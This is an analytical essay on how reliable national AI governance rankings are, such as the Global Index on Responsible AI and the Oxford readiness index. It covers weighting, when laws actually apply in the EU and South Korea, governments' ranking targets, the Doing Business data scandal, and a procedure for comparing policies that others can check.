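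Unrestricted random weights still involve a choice, because on average they treat all seven dimensions as equally important. This raises government strategy from 4% to about 14%. If Tortoise had split research into two dimensions, research would have counted roughly twice as much under these weights. The version that keeps Tortoise's order of weights is a fairer test of its ranking, because it changes the exact numbers, which are hard to defend, but keeps Tortoise's judgement about which dimensions matter more.

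Campello and colleagues built their new rankings from simulated ones, so it is almost true by construction that the new rankings lie closer to the simulated ones than Tortoise's does. They argue that this closeness makes their rankings more robust. They also report that Tortoise's ranking and the order-preserving one disagree about 26% of pairs of countries. This seems too high, because Tortoise's own weights are among those the simulation can draw, and the new ranking is supposed to be very close to a typical draw. The positions in the table are probably more reliable evidence than this figure.

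Campello and colleagues are also concerned that the dimensions overlap. Research correlates with commercial ventures at 0.86 and with development at 0.85, and development correlates with commercial ventures at 0.83. These three dimensions make up 64% of the score, so Tortoise may partly be counting the same strength three times. To correct for this, they used the Choquet integral, a formula that gives less credit for doing well on two dimensions that tend to go together.

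With Tortoise's weights, a mild version of this correction changed the top ten only by swapping Canada with South Korea and Israel with Germany. A stronger version also moved South Korea above the United Kingdom and brought India into tenth place. The United States and China kept the first two places under every method. Singapore lost third place just once, to South Korea, when Campello and colleagues combined the stronger correction with unrestricted weights.

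Whether the correction is an improvement depends on what the index is for. Countries with strong research also tend to have many AI companies, but these are different assets, and an investor could reasonably want to count both. Similarly, GIRAI's indicator on fairness and non-discrimination has a correlation of 0.93 with the dimension it belongs to. Adams and colleagues considered giving it less weight but kept equal weights because they are simpler and easier to explain.

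### Which statements about two countries survive

A comparison between two countries is safest when one scores higher on every pillar. If country A leads country B on AI policy, civil society and enabling conditions, neither different weights nor a geometric average can put B ahead. Only the penalty could reverse their order. Readers can quickly check the published pillar scores to see whether one country leads on all three.

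When each of two countries leads on some pillar, the rank intervals can help show whether their order is secure. If every rank in country A's interval is better than every rank in country B's, A was ahead in at least 13 of the 15 linear models, because each interval leaves out only one rank at either end. The United States (21 to 33) passes this test against China (40 to 72), although they are only 15 places apart in the published ranking. China does not pass it against South Africa (48 to 79), although China ranks 35 places higher. The gap between two ranks is therefore a poor guide to whether their order is secure.

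Even a secure ranking holds only for the index that produced it. The seven indices that Levy Yeyati compared often disagree, and the AGILE Index ranks China above the United States.

The same check applies to claims that a country belongs to a group such as the top ten. Of GIRAI's published top ten, Norway, Italy, Ireland, France, Germany and Slovenia have rank intervals that stay within the top ten. The intervals for the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Latvia and Estonia extend beyond it, so the claim that Latvia is among the ten best countries for responsible AI has much weaker support than the same claim about Norway.

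Overlapping intervals don't show that two countries are tied, however, because one may still outrank the other in every model. *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Nigeria placed 38th with a score of 45.93. Nigeria's interval of 36 to 46 doesn't overlap with Kenya's (50 to 59) or South Africa's, but it does overlap with Egypt's (39 to 48). Egypt may have reached 39th only in models where Nigeria ranked even higher. Checking this would require counting the models in which Egypt outranks Nigeria, as Campello and colleagues did for pairs of countries in the Tortoise index. GIRAI's intervals don't include that count, so Nigeria's lead is well supported over most of Africa but unproven over Egypt.

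Nigeria's lead over Singapore, which is 40th with 45.21 points, is more doubtful. The gap is 0.72 points, and at that score level a first documented case of government misuse lowers a country's score by about 1.8 points.

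## Whether a score reflects rules in force and applied

GIRAI's scores for Nigeria and Singapore describe both countries as they were on 30 September 2025, when its researchers stopped counting new evidence. The report appeared in July 2026, when the scores were nine months old. Adams and colleagues plan to cover October 2025 to September 2027 in the third edition. If that edition also takes nine months to publish, the 2026 scores will remain the latest until mid-2028, when they will be almost three years old.

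An old score can miss a change in the law, and even an up-to-date score can include credit for a law that nobody applies. Readers can spot an outdated score by comparing its date with the dates of changes in the law, but they need evidence of what officials and companies do to tell whether a law is applied.

### Four dates for each rule

"In force" is an ambiguous description, because a law can be in force for years before companies have to do anything. For each law that matters to a claim, it helps to write down four dates and compare them with the index's cut-off date and with today:

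| | EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature adopts the law | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Law enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 22 January 2026 |
| Duties start to apply | 2 December 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| Regulators start to fine ordinary breaches | Not before 2 December 2027 | January 2027 at the earliest |

At GIRAI's cut-off date, legislatures had adopted both laws but none of these duties applied. The scoring scheme in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) separates adopted texts from drafts but has no item for whether a duty applies yet. A binding law earns 12 points for its type on the day of adoption, and a draft earns 1.

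Smaller comparisons can be much more up to date. In an August 2026 paper, Prabhakar and colleagues describe the policies of eight jurisdictions as of the 15th of that month and mention the new EU timetable. A team that sends questionnaires to researchers in 135 countries and reviews the answers several times can hardly work that fast.

### The EU timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

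| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
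| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The EU delayed only part of the Act. The general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026), and the two bans in the last row are new. The regulation also changed some duties, which someone who updated only the dates would miss. For example, companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support such knowledge.

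Many existing systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after December 2027. A company that puts a system on the market before the duties start can keep selling the same model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A coder who enters "applies" in 2028 will therefore be wrong about many of the systems in use, though not about new ones.

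GIRAI's formula gives the AI Act the same credit before and after the postponement. With full marks on every item and the reduction for its defence exemption, the Act gets 14.4 of the 22 points on an indicator, or 65 out of 100. If the formula treated duties that don't apply yet like a draft, the Act would get 2.7 points, or 12 out of 100. That would be too low, because a draft may never become law, while companies have good reason to prepare for a law with a fixed start date. But 65 is too high as a measure of what companies must do today.

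The problem is worst for topics such as human oversight and impact assessments, where the Act's main duties concern high-risk systems. Even on these topics, member states' scores would not drop to zero, because GIRAI also counts the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018.

### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, but the government has chosen not to punish most breaches yet. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, sets out the main duties. Providers of generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and must label output that people could mistake for reality. Providers of "high-impact" AI, such as loan-screening systems, must manage risks, ensure human oversight and keep records. Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations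 may face further safety duties.

South Korea's science ministry is deferring fines for at least a year. It is also deferring investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A company in Seoul therefore risked little more for an ordinary breach in 2026 than one in Tokyo, although Korea's statute has penalties and Japan's does not.

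The fines will be small even when they start. According to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*, failing to label generative AI can cost up to 30 million won, or about $20,400. The maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the threshold at which foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea.

The start date for fines is also uncertain. The grace period ends in January 2027, but in December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government to extend it, according to the Electronic Times' *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (2026). The employers argued that detailed criteria were still unsettled, and smaller companies also said they weren't ready. Their complaint has some support. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* judges that the government didn't prepare sufficiently in 2025, and 김 reported in *어디까지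 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) that critics were still saying in November that it was unclear who had which duties.

Accounts of the law's first year, such as 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, describe an emphasis on guidance over punishment. The number of fines in 2026 would be a poor measure of compliance because the ministry planned a year without fines for ordinary breaches.

The Act has also been amended since it took effect. Since 21 July 2026, it has required public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy and has provided support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). GIRAI's cut-off date came before the Act's entry into force, the grace period and these amendments.

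### What counts as implementation

GIRAI's researchers found some commitment to responsible AI in 128 of 135 countries according to the main text, or 126 according to a foreword. But the average score is only about 35 out of 100, with averages of 55 for the Global North and 27 for the Global South. Where a country had a framework on a topic, the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. These percentages count a country once for each topic on which it has a framework.

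The researchers counted a framework as implemented if they found even one programme, project, institution or activity that the national government had designed, funded or mandated to carry it out. In Brazil, Adams and colleagues cite a working group on AI and employment and a public hearing on AI and the job market as implementation of labour protections. These may well lead to something useful, but neither protects workers from unfair treatment by an algorithm.

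Training courses far outnumber independent oversight bodies, and other lasting institutions are rare too. Of the 104 countries with an active framework, only 23 had standards or certification schemes, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. Reading the 55% as the share of frameworks that governments enforce probably overestimates enforcement by a wide margin.

Some apparent failures to implement rules arise because the rules did not yet apply. GIRAI counts EU laws as frameworks for 21 member states on 10 topics, or up to 210 cases. Countries had frameworks in 42% of all combinations of country and topic, or about 960 cases, so EU law accounts for roughly a fifth of them. Yet at the cut-off date, the AI Act's high-risk duties were still at least ten months away. Adams and colleagues also counted only national initiatives as implementation, even for EU laws, so work by the EU's own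 AI Office did not count as implementation by member states. The 55% therefore includes governments whose rules had not started to apply as well as those that neglected their rules.

Many countries can have frameworks on a topic without acting on them. Transparency is the most widely covered topic, with frameworks in 58% of countries, but researchers found no evidence of implementation in 60% of those cases. Only 36% of countries have frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence, but researchers found evidence of implementation for 59% of them.

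The total score is a poor guide to practice, although one of the report's forewords describes it as showing how far commitments reach "in practice". Initiatives supply at most 6 of the 22 points on each AI policy indicator, and AI policy makes up 60% of the total:

6/22 × 60% = 16.4%

Most of the rest of the score comes from legal texts and general conditions. The separate evidence on initiatives is much more useful than the total score for a claim about implementation.

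Some of that evidence is easy to check. The Netherlands has a law on open government and a public register of government algorithms, and Canada has a directive on automated decisions and a register of AI systems in federal agencies. Readers can check whether a register lists the government systems they know of from news reports or court cases. If several are missing, the register exists but the government isn't keeping it properly. Readers can't do the same for a workshop that a ministry mentions once on its website.

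### When countries publish different amounts

Comparisons of enforcement depend on what regulators publish. Suppose regulator A takes 100 actions against companies and publishes 90% of them, while regulator B takes 300 and publishes 20%. A researcher will find 90 actions by A and 60 by B and conclude that A is stricter, although B acted three times as often.

Even an accurate count of enforcement actions is hard to interpret. A country may have published no fines because companies comply, because a grace period is still running, or because the regulator is inactive or settles cases privately. Totals without a breakdown, such as those from China's enforcement campaigns, show that enforcement took place but not which rules companies broke.

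In GIRAI, evidence that raises a government's score tends to come from different sources than evidence that lowers it. Governments publicise their own programmes but rarely announce their misuse of AI. Researchers documented misuse in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, for example, but not in Turkmenistan. This doesn't mean that Turkmenistan's government uses AI more responsibly. Adams and colleagues argue that the variety of countries with documented misuse shows that such data can be collected. It does, but it doesn't show that researchers are equally likely to discover misuse in every country.

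Reports of harm have a similar weakness. According to Adams and colleagues, incidents recorded by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, rose 46% in 2025. More harm, wider use of AI and better reporting could each explain the rise. A country with more journalists will also appear more dangerous because more of its harms get reported.

Unequal publication could also explain part of the low implementation rate in the Global South. In a foreword to the report, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme instead blames a lack of money, infrastructure and technical staff. Both explanations are plausible. Researchers could test them by taking a random sample of cases without evidence and asking the responsible ministries for documents showing what they had done. If 20% of the Global South's cases without evidence involved real but unpublished work, its rate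 would rise from 45% to 56%, about the same as the current global figure.

The new EU regulation will provide better evidence of enforcement, but it may make comparisons between countries less reliable. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, naming the companies and any penalties. This seems to include decisions to close an investigation without finding a breach, so researchers will be able to calculate how often investigations lead to penalties. But this requirement doesn't cover national authorities, and regulators elsewhere may publish much less. In a few years, the AI Office could look like the world's most active AI regulator partly because its work is the easiest to count. An index can limit this problem by recording "no data" separately from zero.

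### Testing a score against what companies do

The best way to test whether a score reflects practice is to compare it with conduct that researchers measure themselves. GIRAI's statistical audit didn't include this comparison, and neither GIRAI's builders nor Prabhakar and colleagues tried to measure whether policies work. The economists who built the shareholder rights index did at least compare their scores with share ownership.

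Labels on AI-generated images would be a good subject, since researchers can check them without help from companies or regulators. A test could work like this:

1. Choose the most popular image generators in each of 40 countries.
2. From inside each country, request the same set of harmless, realistic images, and record the share that carry a label.
3. Repeat this after a change in the rules, such as the end of Korea's grace period.
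4. Compare the change in that country with the change in countries whose rules stayed the same:

effect = (after − before, where the rules changed) − (after − before, elsewhere)

Suppose the labelled share rises from 50% to 80% in Korea and from 45% to 60% elsewhere. The estimated effect is the 30-point rise in Korea minus the 15-point rise elsewhere, or 15 percentage points. This estimate could be too low, because a company that starts labelling images for Korea may do so worldwide, which would raise the share in the comparison countries too. If the government extends the grace period instead, repeated measurements would show how well companies obey a duty that officials don't enforce.

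Researchers could use the same data to test an index by checking whether countries with higher scores have more labelled images, after allowing for income and the general quality of government, which are linked to both scores and labelling. They should use GIRAI's transparency indicator rather than its total, and where EU members' scores come from EU law, they should count those members as one case. With 40 independent cases, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.43, so it could easily miss a weaker one.

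If the scores failed this test, GIRAI could still accurately describe countries' laws and policies, but there would be no good reason to use it to predict what companies do. Testing a score against harm would be much harder. Researchers can count labels the same way everywhere, but they would need access to banks' records to count wrongly rejected loan applications.

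## How governments use rankings and labels

Several governments have written a target rank in an AI index into their national strategies, although nobody has shown that a higher rank changes what companies do. The target gives officials a reason to raise the score even if nothing else improves.

### Target ranks

Uzbekistan has the clearest ranking target. In October 2024, the President of Uzbekistan's *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set the goal of a place in the top 50 of the Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights calculates. The resolution makes the minister of digital technologies personally accountable for carrying it out, which gives the minister a strong interest in the country's rank.

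Other governments have set similar targets without naming an index. The table compares four targets with the corrected 2025 Oxford ranking, though the last three could also be judged by other measures.

| Country | Target | Rank in the 2025 Oxford index |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | Top 50 by 2030 | 62 |
| Turkey | Top 20 in international AI indices by the end of 2025 | 53 |
| Vietnam | Top 60 in the world and top 5 in ASEAN by 2025 | 45 (5th in ASEAN) |
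| Saudi Arabia | Top 15 in AI | 15 |

Turkey's industry minister announced a ranking target when the government launched its 2021–2025 AI strategy, according to TR Monitor's *The National AI Strategy is launched*. Turkish Minute's *Erdoğan sets new AI goals as previous strategy commitments remain unfulfilled* reports that the country finished 33 places short of the target in the Oxford index. The vice president gave a more favourable account in June 2026, saying that Turkey had risen from 44th in 2021 to 34th by the end of 2024 (Daily Sabah, 2026). These ranks come from the Global AI Index, according to TURKSAM's *Türkiye unveils its artificial intelligence roadmap*.

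A government that doesn't name an index in advance can choose the most flattering one afterwards. In Turkey's case the choice helped less than it seems to, because the higher rank came from the index that covered fewer countries. Turkey placed 34th on the Global AI Index, which covered 83 countries in 2024, and 53rd of 195 on the other index. Those ranks are in the top 41% and the top 27% respectively, and both miss the top 20.

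Vietnam set its target for "AI research, development and application" in January 2021, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application through 2030* (2021). By the Oxford ranking, Vietnam met both parts of its 2025 target and even its 2030 target of a place in the world's top 50. But it only narrowly made the top five in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, with a total of 59.98, calculated from the pillar scores, against 59.87 for Indonesia in sixth place. The Oxford index is also an imperfect test of Vietnam's target because it covers other matters, such as online public services.

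Vietnam's government raised its ambitions in 2026. Its new AI strategy aims for the top three in ASEAN by 2030 and Asia's top ten by 2045, according to Vietnam News Agency's *Vietnam targets top-three ASEAN ranking in AI by 2030*. VnEconomy's *Vietnam aims to join top 30 global nations in data and AI* (2026) reports that a separate data strategy aims for the world's top 30 in data and AI by 2045. Rank is only a small part of these plans. The AI strategy has 32 targets and 97 tasks, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam targets ASEAN AI hub status by 2030*, and many of them concern things officials can count directly, such as trained workers.

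### Announcing a rise

Governments often present a better rank as proof that their policies work. In January 2026, Cambodia's telecommunications ministry announced a rise from 145th to 118th in the Oxford index and called it "remarkable progress", according to AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026). The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness* reports that Kazakhstan's ministry attributed a rise of 16 places to stronger institutions, better infrastructure and more use of AI in public services. These explanations may be partly true, but Oxford Insights had also changed the index's question and indicators between the two editions. Kazakhstan's announcement gave its rank as 60th, which was 58th in the corrected version of the index.

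The President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) reports that the country rose 25 places to 62nd in the Government AI Readiness Index. It gained eight of these places in the 2025 edition, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index*, and the other 17 a year earlier. An earlier statement on the President's website attributed the 17-place rise to the new AI strategy and a new AI centre.

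That explanation is plausible, but mainly because of how the index worked. The president approved the strategy on 14 October 2024, and the 2024 edition already listed Uzbekistan among the countries that had formalised an AI vision that year, according to The Tashkent Times. If the weights were as UCLA's guide describes, having a strategy was worth up to 8 points out of 100. The strategy therefore earned Uzbekistan points towards the target rank it set, before the government had time to carry out much of the plan.

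### Advice and money

Iida and colleagues write that UNESCO and the G20 use the Oxford index as a benchmark, and that governments look to it for recommendations. The researchers call their framework normative because it covers what governments *should* think about to be ready for AI, so a low score is partly a recommendation.

Erkkilä calls this a "policy script", a diagnosis of a problem followed by a set of prescriptions. He argues that the AI rankings he studied steer governments towards competing for talent and away from alternatives such as regulation. His evidence shows what the rankings' producers recommend, but not how many governments followed the advice.

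Outside AI, aid agencies have tied money to governance scores. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American agency, has selected countries for large grants partly by whether they score above the median for their income group on indicators from outside organisations. These have included the World Bank's measures of corruption and, for years, its measures of how easy it is to start a business. AI scores seem to influence advice more than grants so far. If a funder adopted a similar rule for AI, a difference of a tenth of a point, like the one between Vietnam and Indonesia, could decide which country gets the money.

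### China in American debates

Legislators use broad descriptions of China much as ministries use ranks, as a short argument for the policies they want at home. In a June 2023 speech on AI legislation, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, argued that the United States should set norms for AI because the Chinese Communist Party might otherwise set them. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, argued instead that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without burdening developers with European-style regulation.

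China's rules give each argument only limited support. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they place no duties on a company that serves only Americans. China could still influence AI elsewhere, for example through international technical standards or exported models trained to satisfy Chinese regulators. Schumer's warning is more convincing about this kind of influence than about Chinese law.

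Cruz's contrast between innovation and European-style regulation leaves out China's own regulation. In practice, a Chinese company needs approval before it launches a major public chatbot, which no American federal law required in May 2025. Yet Iida and colleagues report that models from DeepSeek and Alibaba rival Western ones at a fraction of the development cost. This is good evidence against the claim that any approval system must cripple an AI industry. China's system may still have held companies back, since nobody knows what they would have built without it. The Measures also exempt research and internal use, so they restrict product launches more than development.

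The argument that "even China regulates AI" has a similar weakness. China does regulate AI, but the duty to file depends on whether a service can influence public opinion, and much of the review concerns political content. An American legislator could not copy that part without violating the constitutional protection of free speech. Anyone citing China in support of a domestic rule should name the specific Chinese rule, such as the duty to label AI-generated images, and explain why it would work elsewhere.

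### Do governments "invest for the index"?

In 2023, the British think tank Chatham House argued that for many states "rising in the rankings has even become a matter of policy". It criticised an older Oxford index in which having an AI strategy counted as much as the share of the population using the internet. A ministry can publish a strategy within months, while connecting millions of people takes years and far more money. Chatham House also worried that treating AI policy as a race could lead governments to skip ethical safeguards that seemed to slow them down.

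Levy Yeyati argues that governments "invest for the index" by spending scarce money on what index producers count, such as polished strategies, patents and showcase institutions, instead of what their citizens need. He thinks Brazil and Chile got little recognition for their work on ethics and rights because the best-known rankings give more credit to patents and commercial success.

Rankings give governments a real incentive to publish AI strategies. On the 2025 Oxford index, the policy capacity pillar makes up 10% of the score and covers a government's AI strategy, its commitment of resources and its international cooperation. Bolivia scores 0 on this pillar and ranks 139th overall. If it scored 80.5, as Uzbekistan does, and nothing else changed, it would rise to 116th. A strategy alone might not earn all 80.5 points, but 23 places is a large gain for work that a small team of officials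 could mostly do from an office.

Countries can also get points for plans they have not carried out. Iida and colleagues write that Turkey's strategy commitments from several years ago "remain unfulfilled", but they give the country 77 out of 100 for policy capacity, the same as Iceland.

The evidence that governments write strategies in order to climb the rankings is much weaker. Chatham House names no strategy that a government wrote for this reason. Levy Yeyati reports that several Latin American countries published strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in indices such as Oxford's, even though they had almost no budget to carry them out. But he calls this evidence anecdotal and doesn't name the countries. Governments can also have other reasons to publish in English, such as attracting investors.

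His larger examples are doubtful too. He suggests that good results on the IMF and AGILE indices reinforced the EU's ambition to become the world's AI regulator through the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before either index existed, so the indices can't have prompted the decision to write it. He also says that the United Arab Emirates set up AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. Perhaps it did, but a country that wants an AI industry would hire the same people even without rankings.

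A better test would compare things that an index counts with similar things that it doesn't. For instance, published strategies count towards a score, but published reports on how much of a strategy the government carried out may not. If countries with rank targets published many more strategies than other countries but no more of these reports, the target would be a likely explanation. If they published more of both, they would seem to be more active in AI policy generally.

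### Can a ranking prompt useful reform?

Defenders of rankings reply that a poor score can expose a gap and help a reformer win an argument inside the government. Even a strategy that officials wrote to raise their country's score can be useful later, because it contains commitments that journalists and legislators can hold the government to. Turkish Minute, for example, could not have reported that Turkey missed its target if the government had not set one.

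Uzbekistan is the best available AI example of a rank target backed by real investment. The 2024 resolution also provided a $50 million interest-free loan for AI development and required the ministry to launch new computing capacity by 1 May 2026. According to the President of Uzbekistan, a supercomputer began work in July 2026, about two months late, and was 90% in use within a month.

Uzbekistan also has good reason to keep investing, because it has few easy points left to gain. It is about 3.2 points behind Chile, which ranks 50th, and full marks for policy capacity would add less than 2 points. To close the gap through infrastructure, which counts for 25% of the total, it would have to raise its infrastructure score from 47 to about 60. A rank target can therefore push a government from writing documents towards investing, if the index gives enough weight to things that are hard to fake.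 But the case doesn't show that the ranking caused the investment, because the same resolution set targets for the value of AI-based software and services and for the number of research laboratories, which may have required new computers anyway.

GIRAI has had less time to influence policy. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) used Nigeria's first place in Africa to draw attention to a call for stronger rules on responsible AI. If Nigeria adopts such rules, researchers could assess the index's influence by checking whether officials cite it and whether they had planned the rules before it appeared.

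The World Bank's *Doing Business* report provides stronger evidence that rankings change policy. In a 2019 article, Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that governments changed their regulations in response to its public ranking, and that Indian officials organised reforms around its indicators. The report is also the best-documented example of how a ranking can go wrong.

### The rise and fall of *Doing Business*

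The World Bank published *Doing Business* from 2003 to 2019. The last edition ranked 190 economies on ten topics, such as starting a business, paying taxes and enforcing contracts. The scores came about as follows:

1. Bank staff defined a standard case for each topic. For starting a business, it was a limited liability company in the largest business city. In very large countries they covered two cities, which for China were Shanghai and Beijing.
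2. Local lawyers, accountants and officials filled in questionnaires on the steps, time and cost that the rules required.
3. Staff checked the answers and rescaled each indicator from 0 for the worst performance to 100 for the best.
4. They averaged the indicators within each topic and then averaged the ten topics.

The time needed to start a business was scored on a scale from 100 days (worst) to half a day (best). A government that cut the time from 30 days to 10 gained about 20 points on this indicator. The indicator made up a quarter of its topic score, and the topic made up a tenth of the overall score, so the overall score rose by half a point. In the middle of the ranking, where scores were close together, that could move a country up several places.

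Governments took the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking seriously. In May 2012, President Vladimir Putin decreed that Russia should rise from 120th to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. In the 2020 edition, it ranked 28th, ahead of Japan and France. Russia had simplified a lot of paperwork, but the ranking didn't cover problems such as political interference in the courts, which can worry investors much more than a slow registry. The rules on paper also didn't reflect what most companies experienced. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett showed in 2015 that the times in *Doing Business* were a poor guide to the times that companies reported in the Bank's own surveys.

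In June 2020, Bank staff reported internally that somebody had altered data improperly. The Bank suspended the report in August and published corrections in December:

| Edition | Economy | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78 | 85 |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 62 | 63 |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16 | 16 |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 34 | 28 |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. Its investigators reported in September 2021 that Chinese officials had repeatedly complained to the Bank's leaders about their country's rank. In a draft of the 2018 edition, China fell from 78th to 85th. The Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital at the time. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, looked into changes to the method that would raise China's rank, such as adding data from Hong Kong. Staff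 eventually changed China's data on starting a business, access to credit and taxes, which added less than a point to its score and returned it to 78th.

The investigators wrote that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had pressured staff to improve China's position. Georgieva, who had since become head of the IMF, denied any wrongdoing. In October 2021 the IMF's board found that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and it kept her in office. Although responsibility is disputed, the Bank's corrections show that the published rank was wrong.

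In the 2020 edition, the changes to Saudi Arabia's data moved it only one place in the ranking, but they put it ahead of Jordan as the most improved economy. The investigators linked this to Saudi Arabia's importance to the Bank, including as a buyer of its advice. The improper changes to Azerbaijan's data lowered its rank.

The Bank ended *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021, the day it released the investigators' findings. Its successor, *Business Ready*, appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies in its first edition. It still has ten topics, but the Bank made several changes:

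- It combines the views of experts with surveys of companies, so it covers practice as well as rules.
- It scores regulations, public services and how efficiently the system works in practice as three separate pillars.
- It publishes no overall rank.
- It publishes detailed data and instructions so that others can recalculate the scores.

Without an overall rank, officials have no single number to complain about or put in a decree. But anyone can still average the three pillar scores and publish a ranking, so the change reduces the pressure on the Bank without removing it.

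### Who pays for AI indices

China had influence over the World Bank as a major shareholder, and Saudi Arabia as a paying client. Producers of AI indices have both kinds of ties to the governments they rank, though there is no evidence that any of them has altered a score as a favour.

Oxford Insights is a consultancy, and its chief executive writes in the 2025 report that it has been a privilege to support many governments as they explore uses of AI. Its advisory council for the index includes an adviser to Bangladesh's AI programme and a director of AI Singapore, a national programme. Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body, supported an earlier edition, according to the *Government AI Readiness Index 2019*.

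People who advise governments on AI are worth consulting because they know things that are hard to learn from outside. But a consultancy that both advises governments and scores them has a commercial reason to keep them happy. Iida and colleagues' report doesn't list which of the ranked governments are clients, so readers can't use it to check whether clients' scores rise faster than those of similar countries.

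Oxford Insights also invites countries to submit evidence for its 2026 edition. This could correct scores that are too low because researchers missed something, but governments that care about their rank are the most likely to respond. Uzbekistan's government has a ranking target, which gives its minister a reason to submit extensive evidence, while a government without a target may submit none. Some countries could therefore rise in the next edition because they provided better documentation.

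Public money also paid for GIRAI. IDRC, Canada's foreign ministry and the American aid agency USAID funded the first edition, with support from France, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists IDRC and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as the index's funders. The United States fell from 5th to 27th between the two editions, and GIRAI's new method is a far more likely explanation than its change of funders. Readers can check this because the index's data and formulas are public.

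The Center's staff also contribute to national AI strategies and sit on government advisory bodies. They may later have to score a strategy they helped write, so the annual report would be more useful if it listed the countries they work with. The Center also has projects with Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation.

Neither international organisations nor national research funding avoids conflicts of interest. The OECD's AI index covers the governments that fund the OECD, and AGILE, which comes from Chinese research institutes, ranks China first. AGILE's heavy emphasis on AI development could explain that result without any favouritism, but a critic would still want to see the data behind each score.

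Google sponsored the Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026, in which France came last and nearly half of French public servants had never used AI at work (Min 2026). On the 2025 Oxford Insights index, France scores 97.18 out of 100 for public sector adoption, the third-highest score of 195 countries. Both results could be accurate, because the Oxford Insights index covers digital policy and online services, while the Google-sponsored index covers whether public servants use AI. But Google sells AI to governments and benefits when they worry about falling behind, so a French minister should read the survey questions before buying anything because of that rank.

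## Choosing or building a comparison that others can check

A minister who doubts a sponsored ranking can instead commission a comparison of the rules in a few countries. The comparison will be much more useful if anyone who disagrees with a score can find the legal text behind it and score that text again. Prabhakar and colleagues set out a procedure for this in their August 2026 framework.

### The procedure

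Their full framework has five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic effects. These contain 25 criteria, which break down into the sub-criteria that evaluators score. The same steps also work for a single question:

1. Fix the question. "Which country regulates AI best?" has no answer that anyone could check. "Who must label AI-generated content, and what happens if they don't?" does.
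2. Declare the scope: which level of government, which types of document, and how to handle texts in other languages. For the United States, this means deciding whether state laws count.
3. Choose a cut-off date and list the whole policy portfolio, giving each instrument's official title, date, legal status and source.
4. Freeze the list before scoring anything. Otherwise an evaluator who dislikes a weak result can go looking for a document that improves it.
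5. Search the listed texts for each item, keep a record of the search, and check for later amendments.
6. Cite the provision behind every score and explain briefly why it earns that score.
7. Score legal force separately from detail.
8. Have at least two evaluators work independently. Calculate how far they agree before they discuss their differences, and keep the original scores alongside the agreed ones.

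When the law changes, the evaluators create a new dated version and keep the old one, so readers can tell whether a country's score rose because of a new law or because someone reinterpreted an existing one.

### What the scores mean

Evaluators score each item from 1 to 5 using written descriptions, or anchors. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Score | Anchor | Example for labelling |
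|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent: a defined search finds no relevant provision | No instrument mentions labels |
| 2 | Vague: the government acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment | A strategy states that people should know when content is artificial |
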